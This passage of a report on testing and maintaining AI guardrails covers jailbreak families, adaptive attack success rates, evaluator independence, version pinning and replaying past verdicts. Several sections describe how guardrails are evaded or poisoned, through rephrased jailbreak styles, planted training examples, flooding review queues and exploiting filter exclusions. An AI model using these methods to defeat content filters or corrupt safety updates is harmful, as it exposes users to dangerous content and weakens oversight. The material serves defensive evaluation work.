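Withholding working attacks leaves customers exposed to them. For the most serious harms, the team should disclose everything immediately and write new variants after the fix. For less serious harms, it could tell the developer the subject and severity of the withheld attacks immediately and provide the full examples after, say, 14 days. The attack families stop being a fair test once the developer has seen them, so the team needs a steady supply of new ones.

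### Why fixed attack sets overstate robustness

Ming and colleagues tested each version of Sangfor's guardrail on threats it had not yet trained on. Versions 0 to 5 had an average F1 score of 63.9 on whichever threat came next. After the update for that threat, the average was 98.1. A customer who saw only the scores on threats already learned would have expected far better protection against the next threat than the guardrail provided.

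The 63.9 average is too low as an estimate for all new attacks, because these threats were added to the programme when the live version was missing them. Guardrails from other developers offer a somewhat fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard-8B, an open model, averaged 85.6 on the six public benchmarks and 66.2 on Sangfor's six new threats. Much of the gap comes from false territorial claims, which its developer may never have intended to block. Without them, its average on the new threats is 75.2, still about ten points below its benchmark average.

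Ming and colleagues also rebuilt three published attacks that Sangfor's pipeline had never trained on, one for each jailbreak technique it had learned. They conclude from the high scores that the guardrail learned the techniques and not only the style of Sangfor's traffic. That is mostly right, but F1 scores don't directly show how much protection was lost. Precision can't exceed 100%, so the share of attacks caught (the true positive rate) must be at least F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 written as a fraction. Subtracting this from 1 gives the largest share of attacks that the final version could have missed on Sangfor's own tests. The published sets contain only attacks, so precision is 100% and the same calculation gives their exact miss rates.

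| Technique | Missed on Sangfor's tests | Missed on the rebuilt attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | At most 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Role-play | At most 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Symbolic maths | At most 5.8% | 14.2% |

For symbolic maths, the guardrail missed at least 2.4 times as large a share of the rebuilt attacks, even though it had just been trained on the same general technique. An auditor using only Sangfor's tests would have underestimated the risk for all three.

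Even the rebuilt attacks are an easy test, because nobody adjusted them after seeing how this guardrail responded. Real attackers can change a blocked request and try again. Ming and colleagues cite studies that report high success rates against frontier models, including *Jailbreaking leading safety-aligned LLMs with simple adaptive attacks*, a 2025 conference paper by Andriushchenko, Flammarion and others. That paper concerns the models' own training rather than separate filters, but filters face the same problem, as Anthropic found before it redesigned its classifiers.

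The block rate on a fixed set is the share of attempts that the guardrail stops, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 63% of the time and within 300 attempts 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a clever attacker learns from each refusal, and trying again doesn't help if there is no hole to find. A red team should therefore report how often it succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts per goal, alongside the block rate on the fixed set.

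### Measures for a moving target

Developers can choose different start and end points when they measure the time from discovery to fix. Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours leaves out both the time before confirmation and the release review, which Ming and colleagues name as one of the two things that now set the pace of updates. For customers, the relevant period starts when anyone first reports the attack and ends when the last customer receives the fix. An auditor should ask for the length of that period as well as the developer's own figure, plus the date of the earliest successful use in the logs, if the developer can find it.

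Any calculation of how long a developer takes to fix findings has to include the ones still open. In a hypothetical record of ten findings, the developer fixed eight in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 days, and two remain open after 60 and 90 days. The average for the fixed findings is 2.1 days. Including the open ones raises it to 16.7 days, and it will keep rising while they stay open. The median for all ten is only 2.5 days, so a developer who reports a median without the average should also have to list every open finding. An average of successful rounds leaves out cases like Sangfor's failure on an attack in a language with little training data.

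The return rate is the share of attacks blocked by an earlier version that work again on a later one. In Sangfor's results on the published classical Chinese attack, version 3 blocked 474 of 500 items and version 5 blocked 435, so at least 39 must have started working again, a return rate of roughly 8% or more over two updates. The true number could be higher, since version 5 may have blocked some that version 3 missed.

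Even a small chance that an update will reopen a fixed hole matters when updates are frequent. If each update had a 2% chance of reopening a particular hole, and the developer closed it again each time, the hole would have an 82% chance of reopening at least once in 84 updates. An annual red-team exercise would miss most of these episodes. Automatic retesting before every release would catch them if someone had kept the original attacks.

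The success rate of attacks first seen after the version's date is the hardest of these measures to collect and probably the most informative. To calculate it, an auditor keeps a frozen copy of the guardrail from, say, 1 June, gathers every new attack that appears in research papers, forums and customer reports during the next three months, and runs them all on that copy. The count must include attacks that the copy already blocks, because dropping them would repeat the selection problem in Sangfor's figures and make the guardrail look worse than it is.

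The result is a rough forecast. If a quarter of the summer's new attacks got past the June version, it is reasonable to expect a similar share of new attacks to get past the September version next autumn, unless the developer can show why the two versions differ. The developer can't study for this test because the attacks don't exist yet when the version is frozen.

### Attacks on the update process

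An attacker who can't get past a guardrail may still be able to influence what it learns. The attacker could try to make it miss a particular harm or block harmless people, such as a rival company's customers or speakers of one language. The second attack gets less attention, and a red team that counts only harmful outputs won't detect it.

A few bad examples can be enough to disable a guardrail. Shire and Kim did so with ten planted prompts. Safeguards like LiSA's confidence check help against random errors in user reports, but the same number of errors aimed at one topic is harder to withstand.

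Sangfor's system shows how a few examples may have a large effect. About 30 examples of a new threat lead to some 4,000 training examples, so each original influences more than a hundred others. The system also turns the description of the threat into instructions for checking labels and reuses them whenever the threat recurs, so bad evidence could distort several later rounds. It could even stop the alarm for unusual conversations from going off, because requests that resemble the misleading examples no longer look unusual once those examples are in the training data.

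Ming and colleagues therefore keep a person at the start of each round. They say they deliberately accept the delay because human confirmation keeps the evidence clean and the system "hard to poison". The reasoning is sound, but they didn't try to poison the system in their experiments. A person will probably reject 30 harmless conversations presented as a threat, but might approve 30 genuine gambling requests without noticing that all of them came from one region. The guardrail could then learn to associate that region's dialect with gambling.

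Attackers could also waste the reviewers' time. If it took 30 similar conversations to trigger a false alarm and 15 minutes to dismiss it, 3,000 conversations would use up 25 hours of staff time. Developers need to limit how much one customer or group of accounts can add to the review queue.

A red team can safely test whether a guardrail's updates can be poisoned by using two isolated copies of the guardrail. It gives both copies the same ordinary data, adds a fixed number of misleading examples to one, and runs the normal update process, including human review, on each. It then compares how the two copies handle the targeted harm and harmless requests from the targeted group. Without the unpoisoned copy, the team could mistake the ordinary side effects of an update for poisoning. The report should state how many examples the team planted and whether it could have submitted them through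 an ordinary account.

### What evaluators can see

Testers can only assess what a developer lets them access, and recent reviews of Anthropic suggest how much this access matters. The reviews focus more on its models' behaviour and capabilities than on customer-facing filters, but an outside tester of a guardrail would face the same restrictions.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Their only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence had suggested. They still thought the claim was probably correct, but mainly because the models' abilities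 were limited. A reader of the public report could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. For a guardrail, the equivalent of those examples would be the attacks that got through, including any that the developer considers too dangerous or embarrassing to publish.

Outside readers also catch plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with that report's conclusion, but again for reasons other than the evidence Anthropic offered.

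Sometimes just preparing material for a review uncovers an incident. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth in a batch that the search had missed. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) reports that six METR staff had joined, with company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. The October review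 was written under older terms that allowed a veto, although Anthropic made no redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), produced under the new arrangement, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than silent omission, but outsiders still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

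### Is an embedded evaluator independent?

Some critics think such trust is misplaced. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants doing audits. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law quoted by Krywko, calls placing auditors among a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

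METR's published record counts against the claim that it simply approves whatever Anthropic writes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic also requires that evaluators not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Even so, METR can publish criticism but can't stop a release, and a company that dislikes the criticism could end the arrangement.

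Appointing several evaluators, as Anthropic says it plans to do, would help because if one team has grown too friendly with the developer, another can disagree with it. A customer or insurer could also choose and pay the guardrail's red team, so that the developer does not hire its own examiner.

### Can auditors keep up?

Even a fully independent auditor may be too slow. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date the review covers. A guardrail updated at Sangfor's pace would have changed about 26 times in that time. Krywko also reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit and that qualified people are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He adds that auditors mainly need access to people,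 because a million documents can be as useless as none.

METR (2026) proposes assessing a whole company periodically instead of each model at release. METR piloted this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The findings apply to the period from 16 February to 16 March. A periodic audit of a guardrail could likewise examine how the developer finds threats, tests updates and handles failures, without trying to approve every version.

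Software can do much of the remaining work, since retesting recorded attacks takes few people. Auditors could also pick some updates at random for a full examination. If they examined 10 of 84 updates in a year and eight of the 84 were bad, they would have a 65% chance of catching at least one. If only one was bad, the chance would be 12%, so random checks can expose a careless developer but will usually miss an isolated mistake.

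None of this speeds up the search for new attacks, which still depends on skilled people having time to think. An auditor can't promise that this week's version has no serious holes, and couldn't even if the guardrail changed more slowly. For high-risk changes, the developer can delay release for a short red-team exercise and block the known attack with a temporary rule in the meantime. For other changes, customers will have to accept a version that has passed its automatic tests but that no skilled attacker working on their behalf has yet tried to break.

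## Pinning, releasing and withdrawing versions

Customers of a hosted guardrail usually control updates through the version name they put in each request. A snapshot is a fixed version with its own name, while an alias such as "latest" points to whichever version the provider has chosen. Customers who pin a snapshot keep it until they switch or the provider retires it.

OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists the alias "omni-moderation-latest" and a single snapshot, dated 26 September 2024, for the company's moderation service. Both names currently refer to the same model. If OpenAI releases a second snapshot and moves the alias to it, customers using the alias will get scores from the new snapshot that day, while those using the old snapshot will not.

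A version labelled "latest" is not necessarily recent. OpenAI published *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* in June 2026, but its test results date from the model's release and don't cover newer datasets.

### What a version number covers

Google's Model Armor, which filters prompts and replies, has numbered versions and two main aliases, Latest and Stable. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, Latest changes often, and Stable is the default for live services. Google recommends that customers who need "fixed, unchanged behavior" use a numbered version.

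Pinning a version number may not guarantee that the filter stays the same. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* dates version 3 to May 2026 but lists an upgrade to its hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content filters on 20 July. Version 4 came out on 18 September and got a better jailbreak filter on 12 November, also without a new version number. Unless Google kept the older builds for customers who had already pinned them, an October test of version 4 evaluated a different filter from the one running in December.

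Google made both changes while the version was still Latest, and it lists no changes to version 3 since that version became Stable. A customer who wants a version that stays fixed should therefore wait until it becomes Stable before testing and pinning it. Auditors should record the date and region as well as the version number, because Stable means version 3 in most regions but version 1 in Seoul. Pinning does not affect Model Armor's filters for malicious links and sensitive data.

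AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version on Amazon Bedrock as a snapshot of the customer's own guardrail settings. A numbered version keeps those settings fixed but doesn't guarantee that the models applying them will stay the same. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) announced that content filters on the Standard tier could now detect harmful content in code, so customers on that tier might have seen new blocks without changing any settings. AWS also offers an older Classic tier, and its *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* gives untested thresholds as one reason to stay on it for a while.

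Some customers run a vendor's guardrail on their own servers and choose when to install each release. Lakera's *Container version* (2026) describes a release tagged "stable" that contained a retrained model for detecting prompt injection (instructions meant to hijack the main model) and fixes for three security flaws in the surrounding software. A customer who rejected the retrained model would also have missed those fixes, so vendors should release model updates and security fixes separately where they can.

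### When a pinned version retires

Pins expire because providers eventually retire old versions. The table compares Google's terms, OpenAI's terms and Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*.

| | OpenAI | Google Model Armor | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual notice | At least six months for generally available models | 90 days after a newer version becomes Stable | Six months for generally available models |
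| Shorter notice | If safety or compliance requires it, and for preview models | None stated | One month for preview models |
| Requests to a retired version | Fail | Go to the Stable version | Fail |

Google's approach keeps the filter running but can change its verdicts before the customer is ready. Google plans to retire versions 1 and 2 in most regions on 17 December 2026, and customers in those regions who are still pinned to version 1 will move directly to version 3.

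If the request fails instead, the outcome depends on the customer's code. An application that treats an error as "not flagged" would let everything through. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a setting that blocks requests whenever the moderation service fails. Customers can check their code in advance by sending a test request with a version name that doesn't exist.

A replacement may also use different categories. Mistral's old moderation model gave one score for dangerous and criminal content, but the model Mistral released in March 2026 splits that category in two. If a customer blocks anything that scores 0.50 or more, a request that scored 0.60 on the old category might score 0.40 on each new one and get through.

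Sometimes a provider closes the whole service. Jigsaw, a Google unit, runs Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will close the service after 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct help with migration.

### Finding the new threshold

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective's model changed periodically without version numbers. When researchers rescored old text from the language model GPT-3 after the scoring model had changed, a measure of its most toxic output fell from 0.75 to 0.62, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A website that hid comments above a fixed score could have started hiding fewer of them without knowing why.

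*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) recommends rescoring a fixed control set to detect such shifts. If the set has labels, a guardrail customer can also use it to choose a new threshold.

A hypothetical customer blocks requests that score 0.50 or more. It runs the old and new versions of the guardrail on a fixed set of 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests.

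| Version and threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.50 | 100 (1.0%) | 900 (90.0%) |
| New, 0.50 | 240 (2.4%) | 950 (95.0%) |
| New, 0.60 | 128 (1.3%) | 926 (92.6%) |
| New, 0.64 | 100 (1.0%) | 917 (91.7%) |
| New, 0.70 | 66 (0.7%) | 897 (89.7%) |

To restore the old false positive rate, the customer sorts the harmless requests by their new scores, from highest to lowest. The old version blocked 100 of them, so the new threshold has to fall between the 100th and 101st scores. If those are 0.641 and 0.638, a threshold of 0.64 works.

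At a threshold of 0.64, the new version catches 17 more harmful requests than the old one without wrongly blocking more harmless ones. At 0.50 it seemed to catch 50 more, but 33 of those came from blocking more requests overall. If it had caught only 880 harmful requests at 0.64, it would have been worse than the old version at the same false positive rate, and the customer would have had good reason to stay on the old one.

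With 100 wrongful blocks in 10,000 harmless requests, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. With only 1,000 requests, the range would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. The customer should check the new threshold of 0.64 on a second set, because it was chosen to fit the first. The customer should also control who can add requests to either set, to prevent the kind of poisoning that Shire and Kim demonstrated.

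If a service returns several scores, the customer should also measure the false positive rate of the final verdict. OpenAI's service returns thirteen, and if a customer set each threshold to block 1% of harmless requests, the thresholds together could block up to 13%.

Recalibration may become easier. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI promised scores that would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". It has listed no newer snapshot since, so customers can't yet test that promise.

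### For and against pinning

If a pin really freezes the guardrail, a test from March still describes it in June, and the customer can rule out an update as the cause if complaints rise. Each customer can also test a new version on its own traffic before switching, whereas an alias can expose all of its users to a faulty update on the same day.

But pinning leaves known weaknesses unfixed. Model Armor customers pinned to version 3 don't get version 4's better detection of jailbreaks or of malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. Attackers can also get a hint about where version 3 is weaker from Google's public release notes. At Sangfor's recent pace, a customer who pinned a version for 90 days would miss about 21 updates.

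A fixed version is also easier to attack, because an attacker can study it for weeks and a method that works will probably keep working against every customer pinned to it. How long to pin a version should therefore depend on who is attacking and what they could gain. A long pin is reasonable for a filter that blocks rude language in a homework app, but not for one that screens requests about nerve agents.

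### Expiry dates, notice and emergency rules

An expiry date limits how old a pinned version can get. Ninety days gives most customers enough time to test a replacement, but it is a long time to leave a serious flaw unfixed.

Advance notice lets customers do that testing before the switch, although dates can change. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google announced on 3 August 2026 that it would promote version 3 to Stable on 31 August and retire versions 1 and 2 on 29 November. On 2 September it postponed the promotion to 25 September at the latest but kept the retirement date, which could have left customers only 65 days to migrate. It promoted version 3 on 18 September and moved the retirement to 17 December, which restored the full 90 days.

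Neither arrangement helps with an attack that is already under way. Providers and customers also need a quick way to add narrow rules. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* describes one such feature, "rapid" custom categories, added in May 2024. It lets customers define an emerging harmful pattern and scan text and images for matches.

A customer could pin the classifier and still accept emergency rules automatically, as long as each combination has its own name, such as "version 3 with rule 17". The developer can run a new rule on stored harmless traffic within minutes, release it to a few users first, and run the full tests afterwards. The 72-hour limit from the example change plan would apply here too.

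Only rules that add blocks should qualify for fast-track release. In September 2026, Google released a preview of rules that let customers reduce false positives by listing words or patterns to exclude. A badly written exclusion could give attackers a phrase that gets harmful requests past the filter, so exclusions need testing on harmful items before they go live.

### Releasing an update in stages

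A new version that has passed its acceptance tests can first run alongside the old one, checking copies of live requests while only the old version's verdicts take effect. If a service handles 100,000 requests a day and the versions disagree on 1.2% of them, reviewers have 1,200 disagreements a day to sample. A week-long trial covers weekday and weekend traffic. The trial doesn't show how users would react to the new version's blocks, because they never see those blocks and so can't rephrase their requests or appeal in response.

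Next, the new version takes over a small share of traffic. The developer should assign whole accounts to it, not individual requests. If requests were assigned at random, an attacker could resend a blocked request until it reached a version that let it through.

The size of the share determines how quickly an alarm can go off. Suppose the guardrail has the error rates from the first section's example, and so blocks 1.89% of requests, and an update doubles its wrongful blocks. The alarm goes off when daily blocks are three standard deviations above normal.

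| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Normal blocks | Alarm at | Average after the faulty update | Chance of an alarm on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 19 | 32 | 29 | About 30% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 189 | 230 | 288 | Over 99% |

Sending only 1% of traffic to the new version limits the damage, but this fault could then go unnoticed for several days. The developer should also compare the new version with the old one over the same hours, because a wave of attacks would raise blocks on both. Alarms should also cover sudden falls in blocks and changes within a single language or category.

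Appeals take longer to arrive than blocks, so each stage has to last long enough for people to file them and for staff to read them. The company Moveworks released a toxicity-filter update to three groups of customers, on 20, 22 and 24 April (Merchia, 2026, *Minor ML Update*). Two days between groups is enough to notice a jump in blocks, but probably not enough to learn from appeals.

If no alarms go off, the developer can route half the traffic to the new version, and then all of it. The developer should keep the old version ready throughout and decide in advance what will trigger a rollback.

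A rollback has to restore the threshold along with the model. If the customer in the recalibration example returned to the old version but left the threshold at 0.64, the guardrail would miss harmful requests that it used to catch. Rolling back also brings back any vulnerability the update fixed, so the developer may need to add an emergency rule first.

### Harm that nobody reports

Live monitoring finds wrongful blocks much more readily than missed attacks, because users may complain when a harmless request is blocked but won't complain about getting the dangerous instructions they wanted. Google's conditions for promoting a Model Armor version to Stable include testing, steady daily use and few customer issues. The last condition favours versions that block too little, because customers may never learn about the attacks that got through.

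Monitoring block rates doesn't reliably show when an update has stopped catching a rare harm. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,890 of 100,000 daily requests, including five that ask for help with nerve agents. If an update misses all five, daily blocks fall to 1,885, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 43 in either direction.

Reviewers can look for missed attacks in a random sample of the requests that the guardrail allowed. In the first section's example, about one allowed request in 1,000 was harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 a day would find about one a day. If an update doubled the number of misses, the reviewer could take a week or more to notice. Reading requests that scored just below the threshold would find more missed attacks per hour, but it would miss harms that the guardrail fails to detect and scores near zero.

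The developer can also send known attacks through ordinary accounts every hour and raise an alarm if one gets through. This would catch the nerve agent fault quickly if those attacks included requests of that kind. New kinds of attack would still go unnoticed until a person recognised one.

### CrowdStrike's fast lane

In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' Windows computers. The company had careful release procedures, but they didn't cover that update. Its Falcon sensor looks for signs of attack on each machine, using a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

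CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It put sensor releases, which contained new code and machine-learning models, through automated and manual tests, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out "Rapid Response Content", pattern-matching rules for new attack techniques, without a staged release. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers could control versions only for sensor releases.

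CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when sensor version 7.11 introduced a new type of rule. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every test and every early rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to look up the missing value.

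On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The software that checked new rules was written on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it passed the rule. When sensors looked up the 21st value, they read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it took until 29 July for the number of Windows sensors online to return to about 99% of its level before the update. The company had trusted the new rules because of a stress test in March, the automatic checker and four earlier rules of the same type that had worked. None of these had tested the 21st field with anything but a wildcard.

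Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It began testing every field with specific values and testing every new rule before release. It now sends rapid content to a small group first and then to progressively larger ones, waiting after each step. Customers can decide where and when to install it, and can subscribe to release notes. CrowdStrike also hired two outside security firms to review the code.

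A guardrail developer could easily make the same mistake by testing new weights for weeks but sending out rule changes within minutes. For example, every rule so far might have its language field set to "any", so the first rule set to Vietnamese would run code that no earlier test had reached. Running each rule in a full copy of the service, and then on a small share of traffic, would catch many such faults with little delay.

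Staged release would probably help a guardrail less than it would have helped CrowdStrike. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, so even a small first group would have revealed the fault. A rule that stops a guardrail from recognising one kind of attack might pass through every stage unnoticed. A developer can restore a hosted guardrail centrally, without repairing customers' machines, but can't take back harmful instructions that a user has already read.

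CrowdStrike puts each new Windows sensor release through Microsoft's certification programme with the rule files current at the time, so the certification of version 7.11, released in February, could not cover a rule file written in July. A guardrail certificate that covers the weights but not later rule files would have the same gap.

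## Reproducing a past verdict and proving which version gave it

On 12 March, a guardrail blocks a toxicology student's question about lethal doses of a common painkiller, and the service suspends her account. She appeals on 20 November. If the developer updates as often as Sangfor recently has, about 58 updates separate the two dates. The developer now has three questions to answer:

1. What did the guardrail decide in March? Only a record made at the time can show this.
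2. Would the March version decide the same way again? Someone has to run the stored question through that version, a process called replay.
3. Does today's version agree? Anyone with access to the live service can find out in seconds.

The third question is the easiest to answer, but the answer reveals little about the March verdict. Suppose the March version gave the student's question a score of 0.53 and blocked it at a threshold of 0.50. Today's version gives it 0.58 and allows it, because the threshold is now 0.64. A developer who compared only the two verdicts might tell her that an update had corrected the mistake, when the question's score rose and the threshold rose by more.

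A matching verdict can also mislead. If the guardrail learns from its own past verdicts, today's version may block the question only because of the March verdict.

### What a decision record has to hold

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there restore the guardrail and repeat the decision.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact input, or a hash of it | Identifies the text that the guardrail judged |
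| Earlier messages, attachments, and the main model's reply if the guardrail screens replies | A question about doses may get a different verdict after a conversation about suicide |
| Versions of the classifier, policy text, rules and stored examples, and of the main model if the guardrail reads its activations | Identifies everything to restore |
| The unrounded score, the threshold and the verdict | Shows how close the decision was |
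| Number format, chip type, software versions, batch size and random seed | Any of these can change the score even if the weights stay the same |
| Time, region and customer settings | One alias can point to different versions in different regions |
| Errors and timeouts | The application may have blocked the request because the check failed |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text or file. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. If the student still has her question, the developer can hash it and check it against the record, but the match will fail if she retypes the question and adds a space. A hash can't be turned back into the text, so nobody can replay the question unless someone kept it.

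Some of this information is easy to collect. OpenAI suggests using its moderation service's category scores for logging and audit trails. The service can also return an error instead of scores, and that error belongs in the record too. Developers are more likely to forget the technical settings. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a study of variation between runs, reports that its saved files did not record the number formats or software versions for every run. In three of its experiments the batch size also differed between runs, so the researchers couldn't attribute the differences in results to the factor they were testing.

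At 4 kilobytes per record, a service with 100,000 requests a day would produce about 146 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Privacy limits how much a developer can keep more than storage cost does.

### How long to keep it

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page. Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Technical standards may eventually specify what other systems must log, but only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by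 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

According to a guide by the vendor Flux Point Studios, the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, and only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A company that sells a guardrail for customers to run on their own servers may control no logs. The customers, as deployers of a high-risk system, must also keep their logs for at least six months.

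If the student had been using a high-risk system after these duties start in December 2027, the developer could lawfully have deleted the record of her verdict as early as 12 September, ten weeks before she appealed. It would still have needed to keep the documentation for the version that blocked her. A developer should therefore keep decision records for as long as users can appeal, plus the time it takes to settle an appeal, even if that is longer than six months.

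Keeping conversations longer conflicts with privacy, because people ask chatbots about their health, sex lives and crimes. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids companies to keep personal data longer than necessary and often lets people demand its deletion. It makes exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim, but the possibility of wanting to replay a conversation later is a weak reason to keep all of them.

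Developers can reduce the conflict by keeping the full text of blocked requests and only a random sample of allowed ones. In the first section's example, the guardrail blocked 189 of 10,000 requests, so this would remove most of the stored text. But if an allowed request later contributes to serious harm, the developer probably won't have its text. Developers can also encrypt each record with its own key. Destroying that key makes the record's text unreadable, including in backups, without affecting other records.

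Even if the developer keeps only hashes, someone who suspects that the student asked about a particular drug could confirm it by hashing likely questions until one matched. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, store that value with the record, and delete both together.

### Showing the version and rerunning old cases

The FDA asks medical-device manufacturers that submit a change plan how they will show version information when a user reviews the device's outputs, and how they will track adverse events for different updates. If a device must carry a unique device identifier on its label, a new version needs a new identifier. A doctor who reads an old scan result can then find out which software produced it.

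A guardrail could do the same by putting a version code on every notice of a blocked request. The student could then quote the code in her appeal. A public version number could help attackers, so the code could be a random one that only the developer and auditor can look up.

The FDA also asks whether a manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model, whether patients and users will see the new results, and how the manufacturer will tell them about clinically meaningful differences. For example, if an update corrects a fault that made the model miss early signs of a disease, a patient whose scan looked clear last year needs to know that the result may have been wrong.

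Some guardrail errors deserve the same treatment, though rechecking most blocked jokes months later would help nobody. Suppose an update fixes a fault that blocked harmless questions in Vietnamese. Rerunning the stored blocked requests would show which users lost their accounts because of the fault, and the developer could restore those accounts without waiting for appeals. The developer could also rerun allowed requests to look for past misuse, but it should not punish people for breaking a policy that didn't exist when they wrote the request.

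### Why the same weights can give different scores

A language model performs billions of additions to judge one request. The chip rounds after each one, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes this variation mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. The student's score in March therefore depended slightly on how many other people were using the service at that moment. The paper also shows that a popular explanation, that a chip's many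 cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time.

The lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It used temperature 0, a setting at which the model always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so every answer should have been the same, but the lab got 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The lab then fixed the order of the additions so that it no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

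At higher temperatures the model chooses tokens partly at random, so a replay also needs the random seed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and answering the same prompt, and found an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

Some of these flips may be scoring errors. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching alone changes refusals. Automatic scoring produced 63 candidate changes, but manual review confirmed only 17, which implies that batching changed about 0.16% of results. Many of the others were refusals worded differently. Across 15 models, the rate before manual review ranged from zero to 2.39%, so a developer can't assume that another model's rate applies to their own. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected flips, 22 recurred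 with standard software and none recurred with batch-invariant arithmetic.

Scores near 0 or 1 are much steadier than scores in the middle. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times in each setting on four models and four types of chip. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The rounding errors were about equally large everywhere in the logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. For a choice between two labels, such as harmful and harmless, the conversion is

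p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the difference between the two logits. A small error δ in z changes the score by about p(1 − p) × δ. That is 0.25δ at a score of 0.5, but only 0.01δ at 0.99.

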